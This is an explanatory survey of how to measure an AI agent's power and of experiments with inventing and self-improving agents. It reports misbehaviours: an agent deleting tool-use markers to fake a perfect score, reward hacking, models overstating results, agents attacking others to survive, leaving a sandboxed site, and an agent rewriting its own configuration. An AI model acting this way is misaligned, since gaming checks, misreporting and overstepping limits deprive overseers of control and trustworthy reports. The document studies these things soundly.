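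This matters for building assistants that leave people with more power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment may prefer to give her a control panel full of pointless switches. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) tries a more modest approach, in which the assistant writes only text that another model can easily predict, leaves the important design decisions to the person, and does not try to infer her goal.

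Both the states and the goals come from finite lists in this work. Under one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, adding an unreachable goal leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher can list "get across without getting wet" before anyone has thought of bridges, and the score will rise once the agent can do it. She needs to describe the achievement but not the tool. However, she can still raise the score by dividing one goal into several, as with the four gardens. If she lists four varieties of apple as separate goals, the builder has log₂(1 + 4/4) = 1 bit before it builds anything, which is as much as the bridge gave it on the shorter list.

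### Estimates from transcripts

The calculations so far require known probabilities for a small number of states. Language models that browse websites and call software tools don't have a convenient list of states, and two different sentences may describe the same situation. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents EELMA, a method that estimates empowerment from records of what such agents saw and did.

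EELMA turns each piece of text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then trains two neural networks to pick out, from a batch of later observations, the one that followed a given situation, with and without information about the agent's action. The more that information improves the picks, the more influence the agent had. The later observation comes from a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely, so there is no single horizon to choose. Song and colleagues call the result effective empowerment. Unlike the classical measure, it uses the actions the agent actually takes, so a builder that ignored its bridge would get no credit for it.

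In two text-based puzzles where Song and colleagues could compute the right answer, the estimates followed it closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. They also reworded the descriptions in many ways. A method that counts strings treats every wording as a new state, and its typical error in a grid puzzle was 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for EELMA. So the text encoder can remove some, but not all, of the trivial differences in wording that a list would count as separate states. In another comparison, with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, rewording reduced the average estimate to 0.025 bits when the true value was 0.295.

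Song and colleagues compared four models in four kinds of task on realistic websites. In three of the four, models with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. But four models is a small sample, and the correlation was only 0.39 when they pooled all the results. That was still higher than the correlations for simple measures of variety, such as the number of different states an agent visited, which ranged from −0.04 to 0.16.

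The exceptions are more informative here. In a customer-service test where every model nearly always failed, the smaller models got higher scores because they made up invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages. They were rather like the scrambler with switches, because their actions determined which useless text came back. In another case, a Qwen model left the test's copy of the discussion site Reddit in 40% of its runs and went to real websites, which raised its score even though it failed its tasks. The higher score is wrong as a measure of skill at the assigned task, but it may be right as a measure of power, because the model had gained access to far more than its task involved.

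Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure detects when an agent gains access. They changed an online shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could do its task. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Although the estimator was given no information that logging in was important, it gave entering valid login details an average score of 0.268 bits and entering invalid ones −0.094. (The approximation can be negative, although true information can't.)

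This result is promising for inventions, because researchers could apply the same method to records that contain a new tool. But the estimator learns from what agents have already done, so it can show that a bridge increased someone's influence only after agents have started to use it. Asking a language model to estimate empowerment instead doesn't work well yet. When Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a definition of empowerment and statistics about each state, its scores were 10 to 25 times too high, apparently because it counted variety as control.

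### Novelty in the eyes of an observer

Researchers who study open-endedness have tried to measure novelty itself. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* offers a formal definition with two conditions. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, such as designs, texts or strategies. An observer sees the first t of them, predicts artefact number T and makes an error of ℓ(t, T). The conditions concern the expected error:

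1. Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
2. Learnability: for every T, if t′ lies between t and T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A system is open-ended for an observer if it meets two conditions. The first is that if the observer stops learning, there are always more surprising artefacts to come. The second is that each additional artefact the observer studies makes later ones easier to predict.

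Suppose the builder keeps designing bridges, each better than the last, and an engineer's error grows by one unit for every design she hasn't seen. After 10 designs, her error is 1 for the 11th and 10 for the 20th, so the designs are novel. After 15 designs, her error for the 20th falls to 5, so they are also learnable. The scrambler fails because, once an observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, the next pattern is no harder to predict than the last, and a longer record doesn't help. Hughes and colleagues make this point with a television that shows random noise. If someone keeps switching to channels with unrelated random patterns, there is always something new to see, but the old channels don't help to predict the next one.

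The definition deals well with random variety, and it requires an observer instead of a list of possible bridges. Hughes and colleagues call the choice of observer a very important free parameter. In their illustration, a mouse finds a series of aircraft designs surprising but can't learn from them, a student of engineering can, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft is never surprised. Researchers must also choose a measure of error, which determines which features of an artefact matter. For example, an observer who measures error only by a bridge's colour will miss the change from timber to steel. Hughes and colleagues require researchers to choose this measure before they know anything about the system.

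Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the time span and the observer's memory. AdA, an agent trained on up to 25 billion task variants in a simulated world, produced new abilities for about a month before the novelty levelled off. Hughes and colleagues call this finitely open-ended. A person who reads Wikipedia in a suitable order may keep learning until she begins to forget the earlier articles, after which a longer reading history no longer helps her learn.

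A more basic problem with using the definition to measure power is that it describes what a system produces rather than what an agent can bring about. Biological evolution is open-ended for a human observer, but no organism controls it. A prisoner who keeps writing surprising novels may satisfy both conditions despite having little power. An agent that seized every power station in a country and ran them the same way forever would have a great deal of power but fail the novelty condition. A single bridge wouldn't qualify either, because the conditions apply to a sequence that keeps surprising the observer.

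### Counting what a system produces

Other measures of open-endedness are counts. In 2020, Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues published Enhanced POET, a program that invents obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and trains the walkers to complete them. They measured its progress by the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new course counts only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far and some walker later solves it. The program judges how different two courses are by how differently they rank the walkers, not by how they look.

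These rules exclude most trivial variety. A near copy of an old course is too easy to be counted, and a random jumble of spikes is usually too hard for any walker to solve. The original POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, and its count levelled off, whereas Enhanced POET draws its terrain with small neural networks that can grow more complicated, and its count was still rising when the experiment ended. But the walkers never acquire a new limb or a new action, such as building a bridge over a gap. The count measures the whole program, which both sets the problems and solves them.

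Biologists and artificial-life researchers have used statistics of evolutionary activity since the 1990s. They give each component of a system, such as a gene or species, a counter that goes up by one for every time step it exists. A high count suggests that the component is useful. To find out how much of this is luck, researchers run a "shadow" version of the system in which components are born and die at the same rates but selection is random. If components in the shadow rarely get beyond a count of 5, a bridge design that people are still copying after 100 steps is probably useful, while a pattern of lights that lasts for one step adds nothing.

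In 1998, Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard used these statistics to sort systems into three classes, according to whether their adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded. They placed the fossil record of the past half-billion years in the unbounded class, but Echo, a well-known simulated ecosystem, didn't qualify. In 2001, Alastair Channon reported that his own simulated world, Geb, belonged in the unbounded class. Geb is vastly simpler than the biosphere, so the class evidently includes systems that produce only minor inventions.

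The MODES measures, which Emily Dolson, Anya Vostinar and colleagues published in 2019, split the question into four. They first discard everything that leaves no descendants after a set period, which removes short-lived noise. Suppose a census finds four surviving designs, A to D, and the previous census found only A and B. If C had also survived in some earlier census, then:

- change is 2, because C and D weren't in the previous census;
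- novelty is 1, because only D had never appeared before;
- complexity is the complexity of the most complicated survivor;
- ecology is 2 bits if the four are equally common, because it is the entropy of the mix.

All three counts let the list of designs grow during a run. Researchers have to fix a rule for recognising a new item and a standard of success or survival. This is an advantage over a state set, because a rule can apply to things nobody has thought of. But like the definition by Hughes and colleagues, the counts describe a population or a program. If a valley now has forty kinds of bridge, they record the number of kinds but not who can close the bridges.

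### Success on a growing set of tasks

Measures of success at tasks come closer to measuring an agent's own abilities. Turner and colleagues describe a theoretical version in another appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win. They therefore replace the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows.

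In their example, the agent can go left or right. Going left leads to a choice between two final states. Going right leads to three, but two of these each require one specific action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, so the agent will practically never find them by chance. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the agent's power at the start is 1/2 if it knows nothing about its world, 3/4 if it knows about three of the five final states, and 5/6 if it knows about all five. Going left gives the agent more power until it has found the two rare actions, after which going right gives it more.

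Unlike the ordinary formula, this version gives an agent a higher score when it works out how to do something, even if it stays where it is. The builder gains power both when it understands how to build a bridge and when it finishes one. But the researchers' list includes every final state, even the two that the agent hasn't discovered.

In practice, researchers use a set of tasks and add harder ones as agents improve. This makes the success rate misleading. If an agent passes 8 of 10 tasks, and later passes those 8 plus 3 of 10 harder ones, its rate drops from 80% to 55% even though it can do more. A count of successes avoids the drop, but anyone can raise it by adding easy tasks.

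METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, avoids this problem by placing every task on a common scale. The scale, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon might have a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. Researchers can add tasks that nobody had thought of when they began, as long as they can say how long a person would take.

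METR also doesn't count a collection of short tasks as one long task. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. The parts of a long task have to depend on one another, as in debugging a system where each repair exposes another fault. The scrambler's horizon wouldn't change no matter how many patterns it made. The builder's would rise if the tasks included things that are hard to do without a bridge.

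By this measure, AI models are improving fast. In METR's original data (2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents newer evidence from tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this update added longer and more open-ended tasks. It found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

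METR has struggled to keep its set of tasks up to date. When it enlarged the set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had to estimate the rest. By May, it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. The choice of tasks also affects the score. METR (2026) reports in a note on the measure's limitations that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

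Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

For option creation, the human scale is a more serious limit than any of these. A task that no person has completed has no human time, and inventions are often such tasks. They are also hard to score automatically. Newsroom America describes a task from METR's update in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Someone has to decide what a new kind of thing is worth, and the same difficulty arises when an agent's goal assigns no value to an outcome.

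### From having power to seeking it

A rising score on any of these measures shows that an agent can do more. It doesn't show that the agent tried to become able to do more. GPT-4o logged in to the shop's administration site because it couldn't do its task otherwise, and Song and colleagues say themselves that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is power-seeking. A company may also give its model new tools or train it for longer, in which case the model's power grows through other people's choices. Thorstad adds that even seeking POWER is compatible with a selfless wish to benefit humanity. (An agent designed to maximise its own empowerment, as in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), does seek power, but only because its designers made power its goal.)

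In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) test directly for power-seeking by putting leading language models in charge of a realistic Linux system. They look for behaviour that goes beyond what the task requires, in five categories: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment and concealment. After correcting for errors by the AI judge, they estimate that between 0 and about 5% of each model's behaviour was power-seeking. When they explicitly told models to seek power, the test detected it every time, so it can catch blatant cases, but subtle ones may be harder to detect. The five categories are also a list fixed in advance, so the test might miss an agent that found another way to gain power.

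A growth measure could cover that gap if researchers also considered what the task requires. Suppose the builder's job is to carry parcels across the river. Each attempt to wade takes an hour and a half and works half the time, so each parcel takes three hours on average. A bridge takes 20 hours to build, after which each parcel takes one hour.

| Parcels to deliver | Time by wading | Time with a bridge | What building would suggest |
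|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 hours | 24 hours | The agent paid 12 hours for something its task didn't need |
| 10 | 30 hours | 30 hours | Nothing either way |
| 50 | 150 hours | 70 hours | The agent did its job well |

The agent's power over other goals, such as picking apples, rises from 0.32 bits to 1 bit in every row. The first row is the only one where the agent gives up part of its own task to get that increase.

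Even then, there are other explanations. The builder may have misjudged how long the work would take, so researchers should tell it beforehand. It may expect more parcels tomorrow, so they should sometimes say that this is its last job. It may also have learned in training that good agents build things. To check this, they can offer it a tower that takes just as long to build and leads nowhere. They can also offer a free key to somebody else's bridge, which adds the same power without any building. A builder that ignores the tower, takes the key when it doesn't need it, and spends time building the bridge when there is no key is choosing these things for what they make possible.

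The power-seeking theorems concern what agents do across most goals, so one such job isn't enough to test their conclusion. A test has to assign many goals, including some for which the far bank is useless, such as counting the stones on the near bank. The builder tends to seek power if it spends resources on a bridge under most of these goals. Building only when its job involves crossing shows just that it is competent.

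Researchers who run this test don't need to list every invention beforehand. They can wait to see what the agent makes, add goals that the new thing might serve, and then score every run on the extended list, including the runs in which the agent made nothing. To avoid biasing the list toward the invention, the people who write the goals shouldn't know which agent made it or what that agent's task was. The scores will still depend on their judgement of which goals are worth listing and which are only minor variations of the same goal.

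## What have agents done where they can build and invent?

Agents have built shelters in simulated worlds, rewritten their own code and found mathematics that nobody knew. In most of these experiments, researchers chose the goal and tested how well the agents could invent. Only a few gave agents a chance to gather resources or protect themselves when their task didn't require it. It also matters whether an option was new only to the agent or also to its designers. Even if it was new to the designers, the program they wrote may already have allowed it.

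### Boxes, ramps and blocks

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. At each step, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the reverse. Agents could drag boxes and ramps around and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game, when nobody scored. Agents earned no points for using the objects.

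After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to jump in. Ten million games later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes too.

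The shelters were new to the agents, and riding boxes was new to both the agents and the designers. The simulator's rules had always allowed these behaviors, so an MDP that listed every arrangement of agents and objects would have included the rides from the start.

The hiders took options away from their opponents by locking up the ramps and boxes, so this result bears on power-seeking. But the two teams had exactly opposite goals, so anything that hindered the seekers helped the hiders. The experiment doesn't show what agents with unrelated goals would do. It suggests that competition mattered, because agents that Baker and colleagues rewarded for exploring instead of winning behaved much less like human tool users.

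An agent can also build without an opponent. In *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013), an agent in a world of blocks tried to maximise its empowerment, looking 15 steps ahead. It could pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. Within 100 steps it had rearranged the blocks so that it could reach higher parts of the world. Salge, Glackin and Polani later found in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that agents with different bodies left different structures behind. So what an agent builds to widen its options depends on what it can already do. But empowerment was the agents' only goal, so the results don't show what agents with other goals would build.

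In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4, to play Minecraft. Their system, Voyager, chose its own tasks, wrote a program for each one and revised the program when it failed. It stored working programs in a library so that later programs could reuse them. In 160 rounds, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the earlier methods the researchers tested.

Voyager's programs were new, but the items and recipes were already in the game's code, and GPT-4 had learned about Minecraft from the internet. Voyager also gathered a lot of wood, stone and iron, but its instructions told it to discover as many different things as possible, so this isn't evidence of power-seeking.

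### Agents that rewrite their own code

Voyager couldn't change the program that ran it, but the coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) could. The experiment started with one agent, which was built on a fixed language model and could run commands and view or overwrite files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent studied the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The new version then took a coding test, and if it could still edit code, it joined an archive of possible parents. The selection program was more likely to choose parents with high scores and few descendants, but it could choose any agent in the archive.

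The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test based on real problems in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second test with several programming languages. The agents had given themselves a tool for changing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best. Programmers already knew both ideas, but they were new to the agents. The improvements also helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the agents hadn't used during the run. With it, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the improved one 59.5%.

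The ancestors of the best agent included two that scored worse than their own parents. When the researchers removed the archive, so that each version had to build on the one before, the agents improved less. The result shows that keeping options open, including versions that seem inferior, helps an inventor. But the researchers built the archive and the agents couldn't alter it, so the result doesn't show that inventors will choose to keep their options open.

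The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that changed other parts of the process. Live-SWE-Agent makes new tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates agents partly by their descendants.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes the changes. The agents predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers, and wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows median scores over five runs on tasks the agents hadn't seen.

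| Version | Predicting acceptance | Training the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Agents can't change the improvement procedure | 0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0 | 0.116 |

The starting agent scored zero on the papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

The agents built, among other things, a memory for lessons from earlier versions and a record of how each version had scored. The researchers then gave them a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the original improvement procedure produced a median gain of zero, while the procedure developed during work on papers and robots produced a gain of 0.620. Transferring only the part that solved the earlier tasks produced a gain of 0.100.

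This is a small experimental example of instrumental convergence, since things the agents made for one pair of goals also served a very different goal. But memory and record-keeping gave the agents no control over anyone else, and the researchers had chosen all three goals.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied a similar method to an agent that does AI research. Over eight days, their system AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites of this agent and kept seven. The agent's score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

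Every version had the same budget for each task, so none could improve its score by obtaining more computing power. Instead, the final version made better use of its budget, partly by reducing the resources needed for each step. It sent summaries of its history, rather than the full history, to its language model, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the four outside benchmarks. The fixed budget made the comparison fair, but it also means the experiment couldn't have shown whether an agent would seek more resources.

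An agent that is better at research might also be better at improving research agents. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues used one of the improved agents to propose further rewrites. It averaged 0.780 over three runs, compared with 0.782 for the human-designed agent, so the test was inconclusive.

All these systems had a fixed measure of success. The comparisons are evidence about capability. They show which parts of each system produced the gains, but they don't test whether an agent wanted anything beyond a good score.

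One side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine is more relevant to safety. The language model sometimes falsely reported using a tool, and the researchers wanted agents that prevented this. They recorded real tool use with special markers, and a hidden program checked whether the model's text imitated them. One agent removed the markers from its logs, despite instructions not to change them, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. This disabled a check on the agent's own behaviour, which would be worrying in a more powerful system, but the score is enough to explain why this version succeeded.

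Self-improvement doesn't always make such gaming worse. When AIDE² found that one of its scoring programs crashed on every case if a single case failed, it repaired the program instead of exploiting the fault. On separate tasks about speeding up code, the agents' rate of reward hacking (gains on the measured score that didn't carry over to real use) fell from 55% to 32%. Srikanth and colleagues hadn't selected for this drop and don't know which rewrites caused it.

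Improving one ability can also damage another, just as the workshop replaced a garden. In *RSI-Env* (2026), agents worked on broad goals such as better knowledge or reasoning, without feedback from benchmarks. The agent that worked on knowledge raised its accuracy on factual questions from 82% to 88%, but its score on a difficult science test fell to 53%. The agent that worked on reasoning reached 69.2% on the same science test.

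### Can machines find new uses for things?

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that machines can't invent in the way that organisms do. They start from affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with a goal. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence requires an agent to find and exploit new affordances.
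2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
3. An algorithm can work only with possibilities that its description of the world already allows.
4. So an algorithm can't find truly new uses. Organisms can, because they have goals of their own, starting with staying alive, and their surroundings matter to them.

In one of their examples, a robot has to open coconuts, and the only tool available is an engine block that it uses as a paperweight. The robot might bump into the block and discover that it is hard and has sharp corners. But it also has to realise that these properties matter for opening coconuts. If the solution takes several steps and none of them helps on its own, the robot won't find it through gradual improvement.

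The conclusion doesn't follow from the second premise, because an agent can find one new use without listing them all. A robot could hit coconuts against everything in the room and remember what worked. It would need to recognise an open coconut, but it wouldn't need the concept of a nutcracker. A use that takes many steps is harder to find this way, but the seekers did find one. They had to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, hold on and steer, and they earned no reward until they saw a hider.

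Roli and colleagues could reply that the simulator's rules had already determined everything a box can do. But physics also determines what an engine block can do, and in both cases the descriptions people worked with left out the use. Roli and colleagues have a stronger point about goals. The seekers didn't decide for themselves that finding hiders was worthwhile, and people also supplied the test of success in the coding experiments.

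Some recent inventions were new to everyone. In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster method, found by AI, for multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). For very large matrices with n rows and n columns, the number of steps grows roughly as a power of n. The exponent is 3 for the method taught in schools, and decades of research had reduced it to about 2.37. The new method reduces it to 2.25, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, and outside researchers have since proved the result again. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 5.2 for the best earlier methods and 8 for the school method.

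This refutes the idea that AI can only reproduce what people already know. It is weaker evidence against Roli and colleagues, because mathematicians had already stated the problem and agreed on what would count as a solution. A program that printed every possible sequence of additions and multiplications would eventually have printed the new method, but people had no practical way to search all those sequences for a valuable one.

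In November, as Maier also reports, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have an exponent below 2.25, and formalised the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2. An agent whose only goal was to lower the exponent would now have no reason to keep searching or to collect more computers for the search. Before the proof, it might have gone on indefinitely. Even when inventors keep finding new things, progress towards a particular goal can have an end, and they may not know where it is. (The proof leaves room for methods that are faster at practical sizes without having a lower exponent.)

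AI has been less successful at inventing ways to train AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Epoch AI also found that both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

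*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tests agents on ten research projects in which they try to improve the algorithm that trains a model. On its scale, the existing algorithm scores 0.1 and the best achievable result scores 1. Six systems averaged 0.166, and the best reached 0.250. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 did not change how the model learns, and these averaged 0.126. The other 122 averaged 0.226. With more reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8% to 64%. So agents scored low partly because they often didn't try to change the learning method, where the gains were larger.

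Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, suggests more generally that an agent that keeps revising its work will get diminishing returns unless the set of changes it can reach grows. Running several agents and keeping the best answer would only reach the same limit sooner. In 401 real programming sessions, the amount of code changed fell from one revision to the next. But programmers showed the same pattern before they had AI tools, so the decline doesn't establish the cause. Bobadilla-Suarez proposes an experiment to test the argument but has not run it.

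If the argument is right, an agent that wants to keep improving has a reason to seek new tools or new kinds of access, not just more attempts. That would connect invention to power-seeking, but none of these experiments tested whether agents behave this way.

### Scarcity, survival and shortcuts

A few experiments look for self-preservation or resource gathering. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language models in a grid world where every step used energy. The models could move, reproduce, share energy or attack each other. The researchers gave them no goal, but told them that they would die if they ran out of energy and that they could kill other agents to take their energy.

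In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with little energy left and no food in the world. In another, the agent was told to fetch a treasure beyond a strip of poison and warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a player in a game | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
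| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models learn survival habits from training on human writing. That is a plausible explanation of the attacks, but it differs from instrumental convergence, in which an agent protects itself in order to achieve some further goal. These agents had none. The instructions also described killing as a way to get energy, so a model may simply have continued the story it was given.

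The rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials normally and in one of six when told it was a player in a game. If the framing had no effect, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, gave energy away in 83% of its trials.

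The poison test included a control, a safe path to the same treasure. All the models in the table followed the order every time on the safe path, so they could do the task. But even the models that obeyed advanced only 6.7 steps on average through the poison, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path. The poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, turning back didn't make an agent less likely to complete its task, and a refusal doesn't show that it valued survival more than obedience.

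The agents in that world couldn't make anything new except more agents. The language-model agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) can also create lasting artefacts and give them to each other. Resources are scarce, and the agents need food, can die and reproduce, and can steal energy from their neighbours.

In *OpenLife* (2026), agents operate in the open world instead of a closed simulation. Each call to a language model uses up part of an agent's energy budget, and running out counts as death. The agents responded to this pressure by saving, waiting and changing their strategies. A separate process writes skills that an agent lacks, so the setup combines option creation with self-preservation. However, the designers built in the need for energy, and the agents could have learned from outside sources that they were in an experiment.

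*Instrumental Choices* (2026) has better controls for ordinary task-following. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut that is useful in most versions of the task. The experimenters vary how useful the shortcut is, whether the agent has permission to take it, whether anyone is monitoring, and whether the official procedure works at all. They run each model 168 times. If an agent takes the shortcut just as often when it is useless, usefulness doesn't explain the choice. An agent that takes it only when the official procedure is blocked may just be trying to finish the job.

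In the server tests by Azarm and Wei, agents could write programs and change the system they were managing. The AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 completed tasks (1.8%) as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. These tests give more direct evidence about power-seeking than the invention experiments do, and they suggest it was rare on ordinary tasks. But the tasks were short, whereas AIDE² rewrote its agent over days, and an agent may have little reason to gather resources for a job that will soon be over.

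### Safety when the inventions are unknown

Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman (2020) argued in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that creativity and control are in tension. People value open-ended search because it finds things they didn't think of, but that also makes it hard to specify beforehand what it must not produce.

Hughes and colleagues, in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add that people have to understand what an open-ended system produces to guide it. They want such systems to draw attention to unexpected and possibly important results. If people can no longer learn from the results, the system is unsafe and, by their definition, no longer open-ended for a human observer. They therefore treat understanding as a minimum requirement for a useful system. They consider steering one without ending its creativity an open problem.

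They hope that methods for limiting an agent's side effects could help. One method they cite, relative reachability, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. It has the same problem as the power-seeking theorems, because someone has to specify the states. An agent could avoid the penalty while closing off possibilities that the specification leaves out.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that a safety check can expire as a system keeps producing new things. Let R(t, A) be the harm that an observer expects from a product A, given what she knows at time t, and let ε be the most harm she will accept. If A′ is a later product and A* comes later still, the assurance fails when

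R(t, A′) ≤ ε but R(t, A*) > ε.

Suppose that in January an inspector will accept an expected harm of up to 5. She expects a harm of 1 from the design due in March and 8 from the one due in December, so approving the March design doesn't justify approving everything up to December. But she makes both estimates in January, so the condition covers only dangers she can already assess. She can estimate the harm from a design even when she is uncertain about it, but if the December design is of a kind she has never thought of, she is unaware of it and has no estimate.

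Sheth and colleagues also describe two incidents with OpenClaw, a system of AI agents that people run on their own accounts. In one, an agent began deleting a user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. The software that shortens the agent's working memory had dropped its instruction to ask first. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The first incident was a memory failure and isn't evidence that the agent wanted to avoid being stopped. The second is closer to power-seeking, since the agent changed the rules meant to guide it, but the report doesn't establish what the change was for.

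Developers of self-improving agents currently rely on isolated environments, time limits and logs of every change. Zhang and colleagues also kept the evaluation of their hyperagents outside the agents' control, partly for safety, and warn that such systems may come to change faster than people can audit them. A fixed evaluation lets agents invent new methods while people keep control of the test, but it is reliable only if the information it receives is accurate. The agent that deleted its markers changed the logs that the hidden checking program read, and didn't need to touch the program itself.
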